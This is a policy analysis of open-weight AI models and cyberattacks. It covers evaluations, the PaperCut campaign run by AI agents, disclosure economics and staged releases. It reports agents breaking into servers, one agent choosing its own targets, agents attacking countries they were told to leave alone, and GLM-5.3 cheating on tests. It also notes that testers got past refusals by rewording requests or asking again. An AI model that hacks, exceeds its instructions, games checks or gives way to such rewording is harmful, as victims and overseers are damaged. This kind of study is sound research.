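The scores are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint test instead of 21%. The closed models also ran with some of their safeguards off, so the public would have got weaker results from them than the table shows. Even so, GLM-5.2 added little to what closed models could already do, while GLM-5.3 scored higher than both publicly available closed models in the table.

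Tests of whole attacks show a larger gap. One AISI exercise simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which the attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The network has no defenders, and attackers face no penalty for setting off alerts, so every model would probably do worse against a well-run company.

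### Cheaper runs and few refusals

A model's price may matter more than its peak ability to someone who wants to attack hundreds of organisations. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On smaller tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. But on the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than an older closed model that was not among the leaders, so it saves an attacker money only on work it can finish.

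Refusals did little to hinder the testers. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it refused none of the ten tasks that simply asked it to develop an exploit. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox work to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise and got no refusals from any company that hosted the model, including Z.ai. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

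These results describe the models as released, before anyone has tried to remove their refusals. Honest maintainers need a model that helps with requests that state no criminal purpose, but attackers can get the same help by leaving their purpose out, so it is hard to count the refusal figures as either a risk or a benefit.

### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented criminal use of a model from an open-weight developer was an attack on PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. It began three days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but used a different model. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a network of decoy machines, followed the attacker, who apparently spoke Russian. PaperCut had published a security advisory on 27 August. On the afternoon of 31 August, the attacker downloaded the advisory and copies of the program from before and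 after the fix, then used AI agents to compare them. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker had control of a real server in Australia.

The next morning the attacker started hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the last break-in on 2 September, the campaign had reached at least 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify. Nearly half the servers were in education, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

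Everyone who had installed the new version within four days should have escaped. That is faster than most patching in the Qualys data, where 68% of known-exploited flaws were still open a week after CISA listed them. In some networks, the attacker also used two flaws from 2021 that the victim had never fixed to move from the print server to full control.

The attacker got full control at only 12 organisations, or 3% of those identified, although GreyNoise saw no attempt to follow up on many of the others. Cloudflare's web firewall, an ordinary protection, blocked the attack on at least one target.

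GreyNoise identifies the model only as "a DeepSeek model" running inside Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a model carry out long tasks. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to its models. If the attacker bought access from DeepSeek, the company could in principle have noticed and closed the account, but nobody could have cut off an attacker running a downloaded copy. So the campaign is good evidence that a model from an open-weight developer can support a large attack, but weaker evidence that publishing the weights made the attack possible.

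We can roughly guess what the attacker could have managed without AI. The SQL Slammer worm broke into many servers within seconds in January 2003, and skilled people compare old and new versions of a program by hand. The attacker looked for exploits that other people had already published, so the model may not have worked from the fix alone. GreyNoise had seen the same internet address attacking other companies' products since early July, so the attacker was probably not a beginner.

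The larger saving may have been in labour. Investigators recovered the attacker's project files, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes AI assistance throughout the campaign. Agents ran tools, worked through failures and kept track of next steps across sessions. A team of people could have done the same work, but the attacker would have had to recruit and pay them.

Agents also made mistakes that a careful team might have avoided. The attacker told them to leave 28 countries alone, including Russia and China, yet 20 of the compromised servers were in countries on that list. In July, Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described another campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek as the main offensive tool. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the attacker sent a single instruction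 and the agent then chose its own targets. The agent also exposed its working folder to the internet, which is how researchers were able to see the operation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete multistage attacks but also break instructions in separate tests.

### The PHP flaws

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, nicknamed PHP2Shell, caused far more public alarm than the PaperCut campaign, but the only AI model known to have been involved was closed. An audit that OpenAI paid for in August used the model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. A small group of PHP maintainers had known of the underlying bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

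CJ Moses, one of Amazon's security chiefs, reported that the company's network of decoys had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, while the details were still meant to be secret. Moses said it was unclear how the attacker knew about them (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. The evidence is consistent with a leak, independent discovery by a person or discovery by a model, and nobody has identified a model that the attacker used.

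New exploits appeared within hours of the fix's release. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that evening. The next day, nobody had yet tied any of that traffic to a confirmed break-in, and the security company Defiant had not seen one among the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects. Break-ins followed, and on 28 October Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that one victim was a network with links to the US government.

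Many attackers could have copied the first public exploit, so a capable model would have saved them little work. PHP is very well known, and open-weight models matter more for the thousands of fixes that are too obscure for anyone to publish an exploit.

### Attacks that used closed models

Criminals and spies had run large campaigns with AI before they had an open model as good as GLM-5.3. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that alleged Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic reveals first reported 'AI-orchestrated cyber espionage' campaign using Claude*, 2025). Amazon found that a financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon cited this attack, which hit at least as many devices as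 the PaperCut campaign, as an example of what even unsophisticated attackers can now do.

These cases lower the estimate of what open weights have added, since similar attackers got similar results through services that can ban them. They cannot lower it to zero, because a provider can end a campaign it finds, and an attacker who fears that may attempt less.

Comparing the number of known cases involving closed and open models would be misleading, because the two leave different traces. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse of Claude, but a careful attacker with a privately run model might never appear in the evidence. Investigators usually learn about such models only when the attacker makes a mistake. The agent in Unit 42's case, for example, exposed its own files. Between early October and early November 2026, AI agents that criminals ran on an open-source tool called ARTEX sent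 parts of their working memory to Amazon's decoys.

### What defenders have done with open weights

The same test should apply to the benefits of open weights as to the risks. A defensive use counts as a marginal benefit only if the defender could not have done as well with a closed model.

Madhavapeddy's repair of the OCaml library can be credited to open weights, because the closed model had refused the job. The Firefox experiment was also beneficial, since Mozilla fixed a flaw that attackers might otherwise have found first. That benefit is harder to credit to open weights, because Mythos Preview can do similar work, although only people Anthropic had approved could have used it.

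Open models also do well on tests of defensive work. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It cost roughly half as much to run. Defenders can also benefit from the savings that AISI measured. At AISI's prices, a volunteer with $100 could run about 350 of the smaller tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and eight with Opus 4.5. Open models are also useful to security teams that cannot send logs or customers' data to an outside company, because these teams can host the models privately.

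The largest documented gains for defenders have nonetheless come from closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. No comparable total exists for open models, partly because Anthropic runs a programme and can count its results, whereas a hospital that uses GLM-5.2 to read its own logs has no reason to tell anyone. The lack of a total is therefore weak evidence that defenders gain little from open models, as the lack of attributed attacks was for attackers.

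Researchers have also studied defence less than attack. Most public tests measure whether models can build exploits or solve hacking puzzles. GreyNoise has an index that tests 46 open and closed models on defensive tasks, such as writing rules that detect an attack and working out afterwards what an intruder did. It also records each model's refusal rate, which should show how often closed models refuse to help defenders.

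A school using the same model as the PaperCut attacker could have understood the advisory just as fast, but someone would still have had to install the new version. Defenders gain most when a model finds a flaw before anyone else and the fix reaches users before attackers can read it.

### Data that would show an effect

Nobody has yet attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, let alone to agents that run on open weights. The 395 PaperCut victims are a large number for one campaign, but without a count of similar campaigns it is impossible to say whether they added to the total or replaced others the same attacker would have reached another way. The campaign would barely show up in the usual statistics, because a list of exploited flaws would include it only as two entries with a first attack about four days after the advisory.

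Firms that respond to break-ins could fill much of this gap by recording, for every case, whether they found signs of an AI agent, which model it used, and whether the attacker rented the model or ran a private copy. If investigators examined just 300 randomly chosen intrusions and found no agent running on open weights, the true share would probably be below 1%, provided that they could recognise such an agent. Recognising one is difficult because a competent agent's commands can look like a person's.

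Attacks on flaws that have no public exploit code would be another good indicator. An attacker who uses such a flaw must have built the exploit or obtained it privately, and GLM-5.3 makes building one easier. Companies with decoy networks could count these attacks before and after 28 August 2026. VulnCheck already counts flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, and its count has stayed close to 200 in each period it compared. Chance alone would move a count of that size by about 14 in either direction, so it would need to rise by 30 or more before anyone could be confident of a change.

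Even a clear rise in exploits would not show that open weights caused it, because closed models also improved during 2026 and attackers use both. Timing would help to separate the two. Exploits built by open models should increase soon after a major release of weights and keep appearing after closed providers tighten their safeguards. A rise caused by closed models should slow when those providers ban the accounts responsible.

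Measuring the benefit to defenders also requires better records. If CVE records listed the model used to find each flaw and whether a closed model had refused the same task, researchers could count the flaws that defenders fixed only because someone had published the weights.

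## Where the comparison with vulnerability disclosure holds and fails

Both sides in the debate over open weights borrow arguments from an older dispute about whether to publish software flaws. Supporters of publication said vendors ignored private reports until their customers could read about the flaw. Opponents said publication armed attackers. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, which people now cite as a case for openness, because publication leads to fixes, and as a case for delay, because the vendor gets time first. The comparison only works if someone can write a fix and get it to the people at risk.

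### What a deadline does

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as two decisions. A public body sets a protected period, during which it keeps the flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, while its users bear most of the losses from attacks, so a vendor under no pressure usually patches later than would be best overall. A deadline pushes the vendor to patch sooner because attacks increase once the flaw is public, and the vendor bears some of the damage.

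Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A patch that takes t days costs the vendor 3,600/t to produce. Until the patch comes out, attacks cause losses of 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 10 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of those losses and releases the patch on the date that minimizes its own total cost.

| Deadline | Day of patch | Cost of patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
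|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 19 | 190 | 209 |
| 90 days | 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | 60 | 60 | 330 | 390 |
| Immediate publication | 60 | 60 | 600 | 660 |

Shortening the deadline to 60 days helps, but shortening it further only does harm. The vendor still takes 60 days to release a patch, because working faster would cost it more than it would save, and users are exposed to a public flaw between the deadline and the patch.

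The table includes only losses before the patch comes out. Patch lag adds a further loss to every row. *Network Security*, another economic model, starts from this problem. Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature. If enough users can, the public body can set a shorter deadline, but those who can't may be worse off.

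Deadlines do seem to make vendors release patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the median wait would be 69 days, and at 2.5% a day it would be about 27.

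### Who plays the vendor when weights are published

Public criticism can push the company that trained a model to improve its next one, but not to repair copies it can't reach. Outsiders can't do much of the repair either. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point out that anyone can propose a correction to open-source software, whereas people who have only a model's weights can't confidently predict what a change will do. Without the training data, they can't rebuild the model differently. A business that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the original developer to fix it, just as it would with a closed one.

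The makers of the software the model can attack fit the role better. The release of a capable open model is a warning to all of them that attackers will soon be searching their code, and they can run the same model themselves. But they get no private report and no protected period, because vendors and attackers start looking on the same day, when the weights come out. For every flaw the model can find, the situation is like the bottom row of the table, except that the vendor also has to find the flaw.

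Pressure also works only on people with time to respond. Lbath and colleagues compared how often software owners fixed the flaws that different programmes reported. Owners fixed 71% of the flaws reported by OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service built into projects' own workflow, within 90 days. They fixed 82 of the 87 reported by Google's Big Sleep agent, which sends outside maintainers a small number of selected reports. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,216 AI-generated reports directly, and by early November 2026 they had fixed 5%. A further 1,871 went through a review firm first, and maintainers had fixed 25% of those. The programmes covered different software, and some of the reports may have been recent, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole difference. Even so, publishing a model won't make a volunteer with hundreds of unanswered reports work faster, though it might have that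 effect on a large company that scans its own code.

In another model, from *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for new ones. The intuition is that secrecy protects users very little if attackers can easily find the flaw themselves. Open-weight models make searching easier, so they strengthen the case for publishing individual flaws and fixes promptly. But this doesn't justify releasing the models, because users would have been safer if searching had stayed hard.

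### Five questions about publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against applying conclusions from computer security to their own field. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but they argued that nobody could assume the same of AI research. Their framework amounts to five questions, and the answers for a single flaw differ from those for a model that finds flaws.

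| Question | One flaw in well-maintained software | An open model that is good at finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have obtained this anyway? | Perhaps, if others are searching the same code | Probably, if a rival is about to publish a similar model; some states have their own |
| Can attackers understand and use it? | Only those with the skill to build an attack | Many more, though they still need hardware and a working set-up |
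| Will publication bring more people to work on a defence? | Yes, and they all work on one known fault | Yes, but they are spread across millions of programs |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually, in the form of a patch | A patch for each flaw, but nothing that disables the model |
| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Owners have to install one update | Owners have to install many updates, often in quick succession |

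Even a patch for a single flaw can fail. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite examined 4,080 security fixes and found that about 7% had not fully removed the flaw. But software is unusually easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast it with pathogens, locks and nuclear research. A weakness in a common type of door lock may have a simple fix, but someone has to visit every door to apply it. Publishing how to build a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone develop a defence against it.

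They expected AI misuse to be harder to patch than software because much of it would exploit people. If a model can imitate a relative's voice over the phone, no update will make everyone stop trusting familiar voices. This objection is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because maintainers can fix what it finds. The main difficulty then is the number of fixes, and their benefit depends on how often attackers would have found the same flaws and how many flaws remain.

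### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Rescorla builds on this point in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). A published fix reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts every machine that hasn't installed the fix at risk. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, the owners of those machines would have been better off if the researcher had left the flaw alone.

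The RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is 1.4%, so keeping it secret is fairly safe. If the yearly rate rose to 50%, the chance would be about 16%.

Some people who handle vulnerability reports think AI has already made it much more common for different people to find the same flaw. Three organisations, named by The Hacker News as Wiz, Calif and OpenAI, reported the PHP flaws of October 2026 within six weeks of one another. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public. Valsorda (2026), an open-source maintainer, argues that the bargain behind private reporting no longer holds. Maintainers owed researchers a prompt response because the researchers offered rare insight and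 kept it confidential, but he thinks both the insight and the confidentiality are worth less now.

In April 2026, on an open-source security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw reported with AI's help, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that how easily others could find a flaw depends on what the search cost. A small open model on a home computer might have found it, or Anthropic might have spent tens of thousands of dollars finding it. Dahlman added that dropping the embargo doesn't produce a fix any sooner and interrupts already overloaded maintainers.

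Dahlman's distinction seems right, and it means that one rediscovery rate for all flaws would be misleading. Many teams search PHP for flaws because it runs much of the web, so it is a poor guide to how often people would find the same flaw in an obscure printer driver. People also notice when two teams find the same flaw, but nobody reports that a flaw stayed secret. But a flaw that took a lot of effort to find will take less once anyone can download a model as good as the one that found it, so many more people will be able to look for it.

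Researchers could measure the overlap directly by having two teams search the same code independently. Suppose the first team finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws in the code, for a total of around 400. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 4,000. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

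Fixing everything that either team found would remove 40% of the flaws in the first case and about 4% in the second, so the overlap also indicates how much defenders gain by searching first. If there are few flaws, an attacker who later runs a similar model will often find ones the vendor has already fixed, but if there are thousands, the attacker will find others that are still open. The method works less well if both teams use the same model, because they will tend to find the same easy flaws and the estimated total will be too low.

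### Whether flaws run out

The evidence from before AI is mixed. Rescorla's 2005 study found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. Over the seven and a half years it covered, people reported fewer and fewer flaws in the code that had been there at the start. The decline was slow, and the median flaw in that code went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

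Even careful auditing can miss old flaws. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Provos describes a bug in networking code that he added to OpenBSD in November 1998.

Records from 2026 show many more such finds. From July to October, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, in the software for which Lbath and colleagues could date the code. They see no sign of exhaustion so far. But outside the Linux kernel, they knew the flaw's age for only 2% to 3% of records. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, warns that estimates of undiscovered flaws are highly uncertain, and that people tend to assume tomorrow's rate of discovery will match yesterday's. (Gaynor works for Anthropic.)

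A rise in discoveries doesn't show whether flaws are running out, because better tools find more of them even as the supply falls. Suppose a program contains 500 undiscovered flaws. Each year people find and fix 20% of them, and programmers add 100 more, so the number stays at 500. A new model then doubles the share found to 40%. In the first year people find 200 flaws instead of 100, and the number left falls to 400. It keeps falling until it settles at 250, half the original number, when people are again finding 100 a year.

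The result also depends on how AI affects new code. If programmers using AI added 200 flaws a year in this example, the program would end up with 500 again, despite the better search. Dahlman thinks models have improved much faster at writing working code than at writing secure code. But developers can change how they write software so that whole classes of flaw become rare. Memory-safe languages, which prevent a common kind of programming error, are the best-supported example. As Google moved new Android code to them, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

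Depletion matters most to a release decision when defenders can fix flaws as fast as a model finds them. If a model finds 200 flaws and the maintainers fix 10, the code hardly improves, and anyone else who runs the model can find the other 190.

### Browsers, hospital equipment and human biology

The comparison with disclosure holds best for a browser that updates itself. One company can find the flaw, write the fix and send it to nearly everyone without users having to act. Attackers can still use the patch gap, as the Firefox experiment showed, but pressure on such a vendor protects most users within days.

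A hospital can't update an infusion pump as easily as a browser. The manufacturer may have to retest a change before releasing it, and the hospital has to take the pump out of use to install it. Factories have a similar problem with the computers that control their machinery. If a factory installs updates only during a yearly shutdown, a fix that comes out at a random time waits six months on average. If a device's manufacturer has gone out of business, there may never be a fix, and publishing the flaw mainly helps attackers.

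Government guidance recommends that owners isolate such equipment from other networks, though Lbath and colleagues found no study measuring how well this works. Isolation does protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. But it requires staff who know what equipment is there and how it connects, and the places with the oldest equipment may not have such staff.

Browsers and hospital pumps can also share code. If a flaw in a common image library affects both, the fix may protect browser users within a week, but attackers may use it to work out how to target pumps that stay unpatched for years.

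Human biology is even harder to repair. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei disputed the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

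Covid-19 shows how the same stages would work. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Even this extraordinarily fast fix took 11 months. Vaccinating people took longer, and by the end of 2021 only about half the world's population had completed a first course. Someone with an unpatched computer can disconnect it while waiting for an update. People waiting for a vaccine can avoid one another for a while, though this does great harm, and they still need food and medical care.

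The best reply to Amodei is that a model provides only part of what a biological attack requires. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and must produce and spread the agent without being caught or infected. A hacker can rerun a failed exploit within seconds, whereas a failed laboratory procedure may waste weeks. Governments and companies can also intervene at these physical steps, which a downloaded exploit doesn't require. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can check orders and customers. Some defences, including better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and early detection, work against many diseases, so they can be ready before an outbreak.

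This reply is strong against the idea that instructions alone would give a beginner a pandemic weapon. It is weaker if a model can coach someone through practical work, or if the necessary materials are as easy to get as Amodei fears. It also depends on governments building the defences before the weights are released, since better ventilation can't prevent infections until it is installed. A useful pre-release test would compare how well people complete harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, because a written biology exam can't show whether the model helps with the steps that usually go wrong.

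Under the earlier formula, waiting is worthwhile when (1 − q)pL > b. For biology, the obstacles in a laboratory lower p, the chance that the model is dangerous, but the lack of a quick remedy raises L, the loss if it is. A developer could therefore think a biological attack much less likely than a software attack and still have more reason to delay release because of the biological risk. The developer has to make one decision for both risks, because anyone who downloads the weights to look for browser flaws also gets the model's biological abilities.

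## Whether a staged release buys defenders enough time

A staged release is meant to give software makers a head start over attackers in looking for flaws. The model's developer first shares it with selected defenders, or offers it through a service the developer can monitor, then publishes the weights.

In the strongest version of the proposal, the maintainers of browsers, operating systems and other widely used code get the model first. They use it to find and fix flaws, and their users install the fixes. When attackers later download the weights and search the same code, they find few flaws they can still exploit. The public gets the weights a few months late but keeps the other benefits of openness, and nobody has to prove that the model is harmless. This works only if the restricted stage lasts longer than it takes to find the flaws, write the fixes and install them.

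### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best-known early staged release is that of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine months gave researchers time to study the model, but no patch could protect the public from convincing fake text. Two researchers at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released it.

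The staged releases of 2026 have a clearer purpose, because defenders can fix software. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco among them, and reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. OpenAI has a programme for defenders called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits.

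Neither company plans to release open weights after these programmes. The programmes still count as a first stage, because other developers publish open models with similar abilities some months later.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws.

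The larger model's weights came out on 28 August. Two days earlier, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a model less than half the size, without a similar delay. Unless Flash is much worse at hacking, publishing it first made the delay for the larger model less useful.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, the deadline set in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During those 12 days, anyone could use the model through Moonshot's app or API. Defenders therefore got no lead over attackers, although Moonshot could have closed abusive accounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had also cut hacking data from the model's training.

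Some proposals would replace these improvised holds with fixed tiers. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that more capable models should meet stricter conditions before release. They suggest that in high-stakes fields, developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. They concede that this would need careful design. A database operator can cut off a user who breaks the rules, but once a verified user has the weights, the developer can't stop them from being copied. Meta released LLaMA under a similar arrangement, and the weights leaked within about a week. Giving verified users access through a service avoids this problem, but those users lose the privacy and permanence that make open weights attractive.

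### The lead that already exists

A developer's delay in releasing weights adds to any lead defenders may already have because open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates of the gap in hacking ability range from four months to more than a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

AISI matched models by test score and compared their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, covering skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, which puts it four months behind. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. The estimate of four to seven months combines the two results, but AISI trusts the second less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

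The same method had put the gap at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap now seems to have stopped shrinking. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was roughly unchanged. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out.

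Epoch AI puts cybersecurity results on a single scale, the Cyber ECI, and measures an open model's lag by checking when closed models first reached the same score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026, so a developer can't safely infer the hacking gap from an overall ranking. Lyptus Research compared models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and found open models 5.7 months behind on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder.

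Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models lagged by about eight months on 12 security benchmarks, and by longer in real software. For real software, they compared the date of the first documented case of any AI system finding flaws without human help with that of the first case involving an open-weight model. The open model came about 10 months later if most of its findings had to be correct, and nearly 14 months later if it had to be as accurate as an expert. They treat the 10- and 14-month figures as upper bounds because someone has to build a working system around a model, use it and publish the results, which can take months after the model is good enough.

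The shorter figures are safer for planning a defence, because a company that expects 14 months and gets four will have most of its work unfinished. Even a four-month lead helps only defenders who can use the closed model. It also overstates attackers' disadvantage, since a patient criminal can get a good deal of help from closed models on public sale.

### What a head start achieves

Suppose defenders use a new model to find a flaw and report it on the first day. The vendor takes 100 days to fix it, towards the low end of the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians. Owners then install the fix along the curve used earlier, in which 10% of machines are never patched and the unpatched share of the rest halves every 30 days. If the weights come out after 120 days, the fix has been available for 20 days, and the share of machines still exposed is 0.10 + 0.90 × 2^(−20/30), or 67%.

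That assumes vendors fix every flaw that defenders report. If they fix only a quarter, every machine with one of the unfixed flaws stays exposed, and the average rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67, or 92%. The table also shows what happens if a fix takes 40 days, roughly Chrome's pace in 2026.

| Head start | All flaws fixed, in 100 days | A quarter fixed, in 100 days | All flaws fixed, in 40 days | A quarter fixed, in 40 days |
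|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 days | 67% | 92% | 24% | 81% |
| 210 days | 17% | 79% | 12% | 78% |

In this calculation, a two-week hold on its own protects nobody, because it ends before the fix exists. Even AI-reported flaws in Chrome typically took 16 to 26 days to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an average of two weeks for patching a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average was published less than seven weeks after the programme began, so it probably leaves out most of the slow cases. Even if two weeks were typical, the fix would arrive on the day the hold ended, before anyone had installed it.

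With the longer leads, exposure depends heavily on how many flaws vendors fix. For a 120-day lead, faster fixing cuts exposure from 67% to 24% if vendors fix every flaw, but only from 92% to 81% if they fix a quarter of them.

The calculation favors defenders in some ways. It assumes they find every flaw on the first day, although searching a large program takes time and money. If the typical flaw turned up 30 days into a 120-day stage, the vendor would have only 90 days left and would miss the release. It also assumes that attackers will later find the same flaws and no others, and that no attacker already has a comparable model. Finally, the percentages describe one average flaw, while a real machine has many. Even if vendors fixed 94% of flaws, a machine with ten flaws would have a 46% chance of at least one being unfixed (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

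In other ways, the table overstates the danger. Attackers have never used most published flaws, and a firewall may block an attack on an unpatched machine. Lambert points out that someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to set up a malicious website for victims to visit. The table is most useful for comparing stages, and its figures don't predict how many people attackers will harm.

The same method gives a rough estimate of what defenders gained in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later. The estimate assumes that 143 days was the real lead, because the two models built exploits at almost the same rate in Anthropic's comparison. If vendors fixed everything in 100 days, 43% of machines would still have been exposed when the weights were released. Without Z.ai's two-week hold, the figure would have been 56%.

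So a short hold can help when it extends a lead that other defenders are already using. The Glasswing partners, who had been searching since April, would deserve most of the credit for those 13 percentage points. If vendors fixed only a quarter of the flaws, the hold would lower the figure by only about three points, from 89% to 86%.

The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had less time. They had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3 was public, and a typical fix takes 100 days.

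### Why so many reported flaws stay open

The assumption that vendors fix a quarter of reported flaws is based on totals from programmes that send AI-generated reports to outside maintainers in bulk. Lbath and colleagues compiled these totals at various dates between June 2025 and November 2026.

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
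| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, through the bug bounty site HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues class the first two programmes as curated, because they send a small number of selected reports, and the other four as bulk. They put the overall share of bulk reports that get fixed at 5% to 26%. The 26% figure is for syzbot, an automated tester that sent the Linux kernel's developers 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023. Syzbot uses no language model, so maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI increased the number of reports.

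By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to flag 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Maintainers had received reports of about 530 serious ones and had fixed 75. False reports can't explain most of this difference, because security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and confirmed 90.6% as real. There are too few people to check, report and repair the flaws, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

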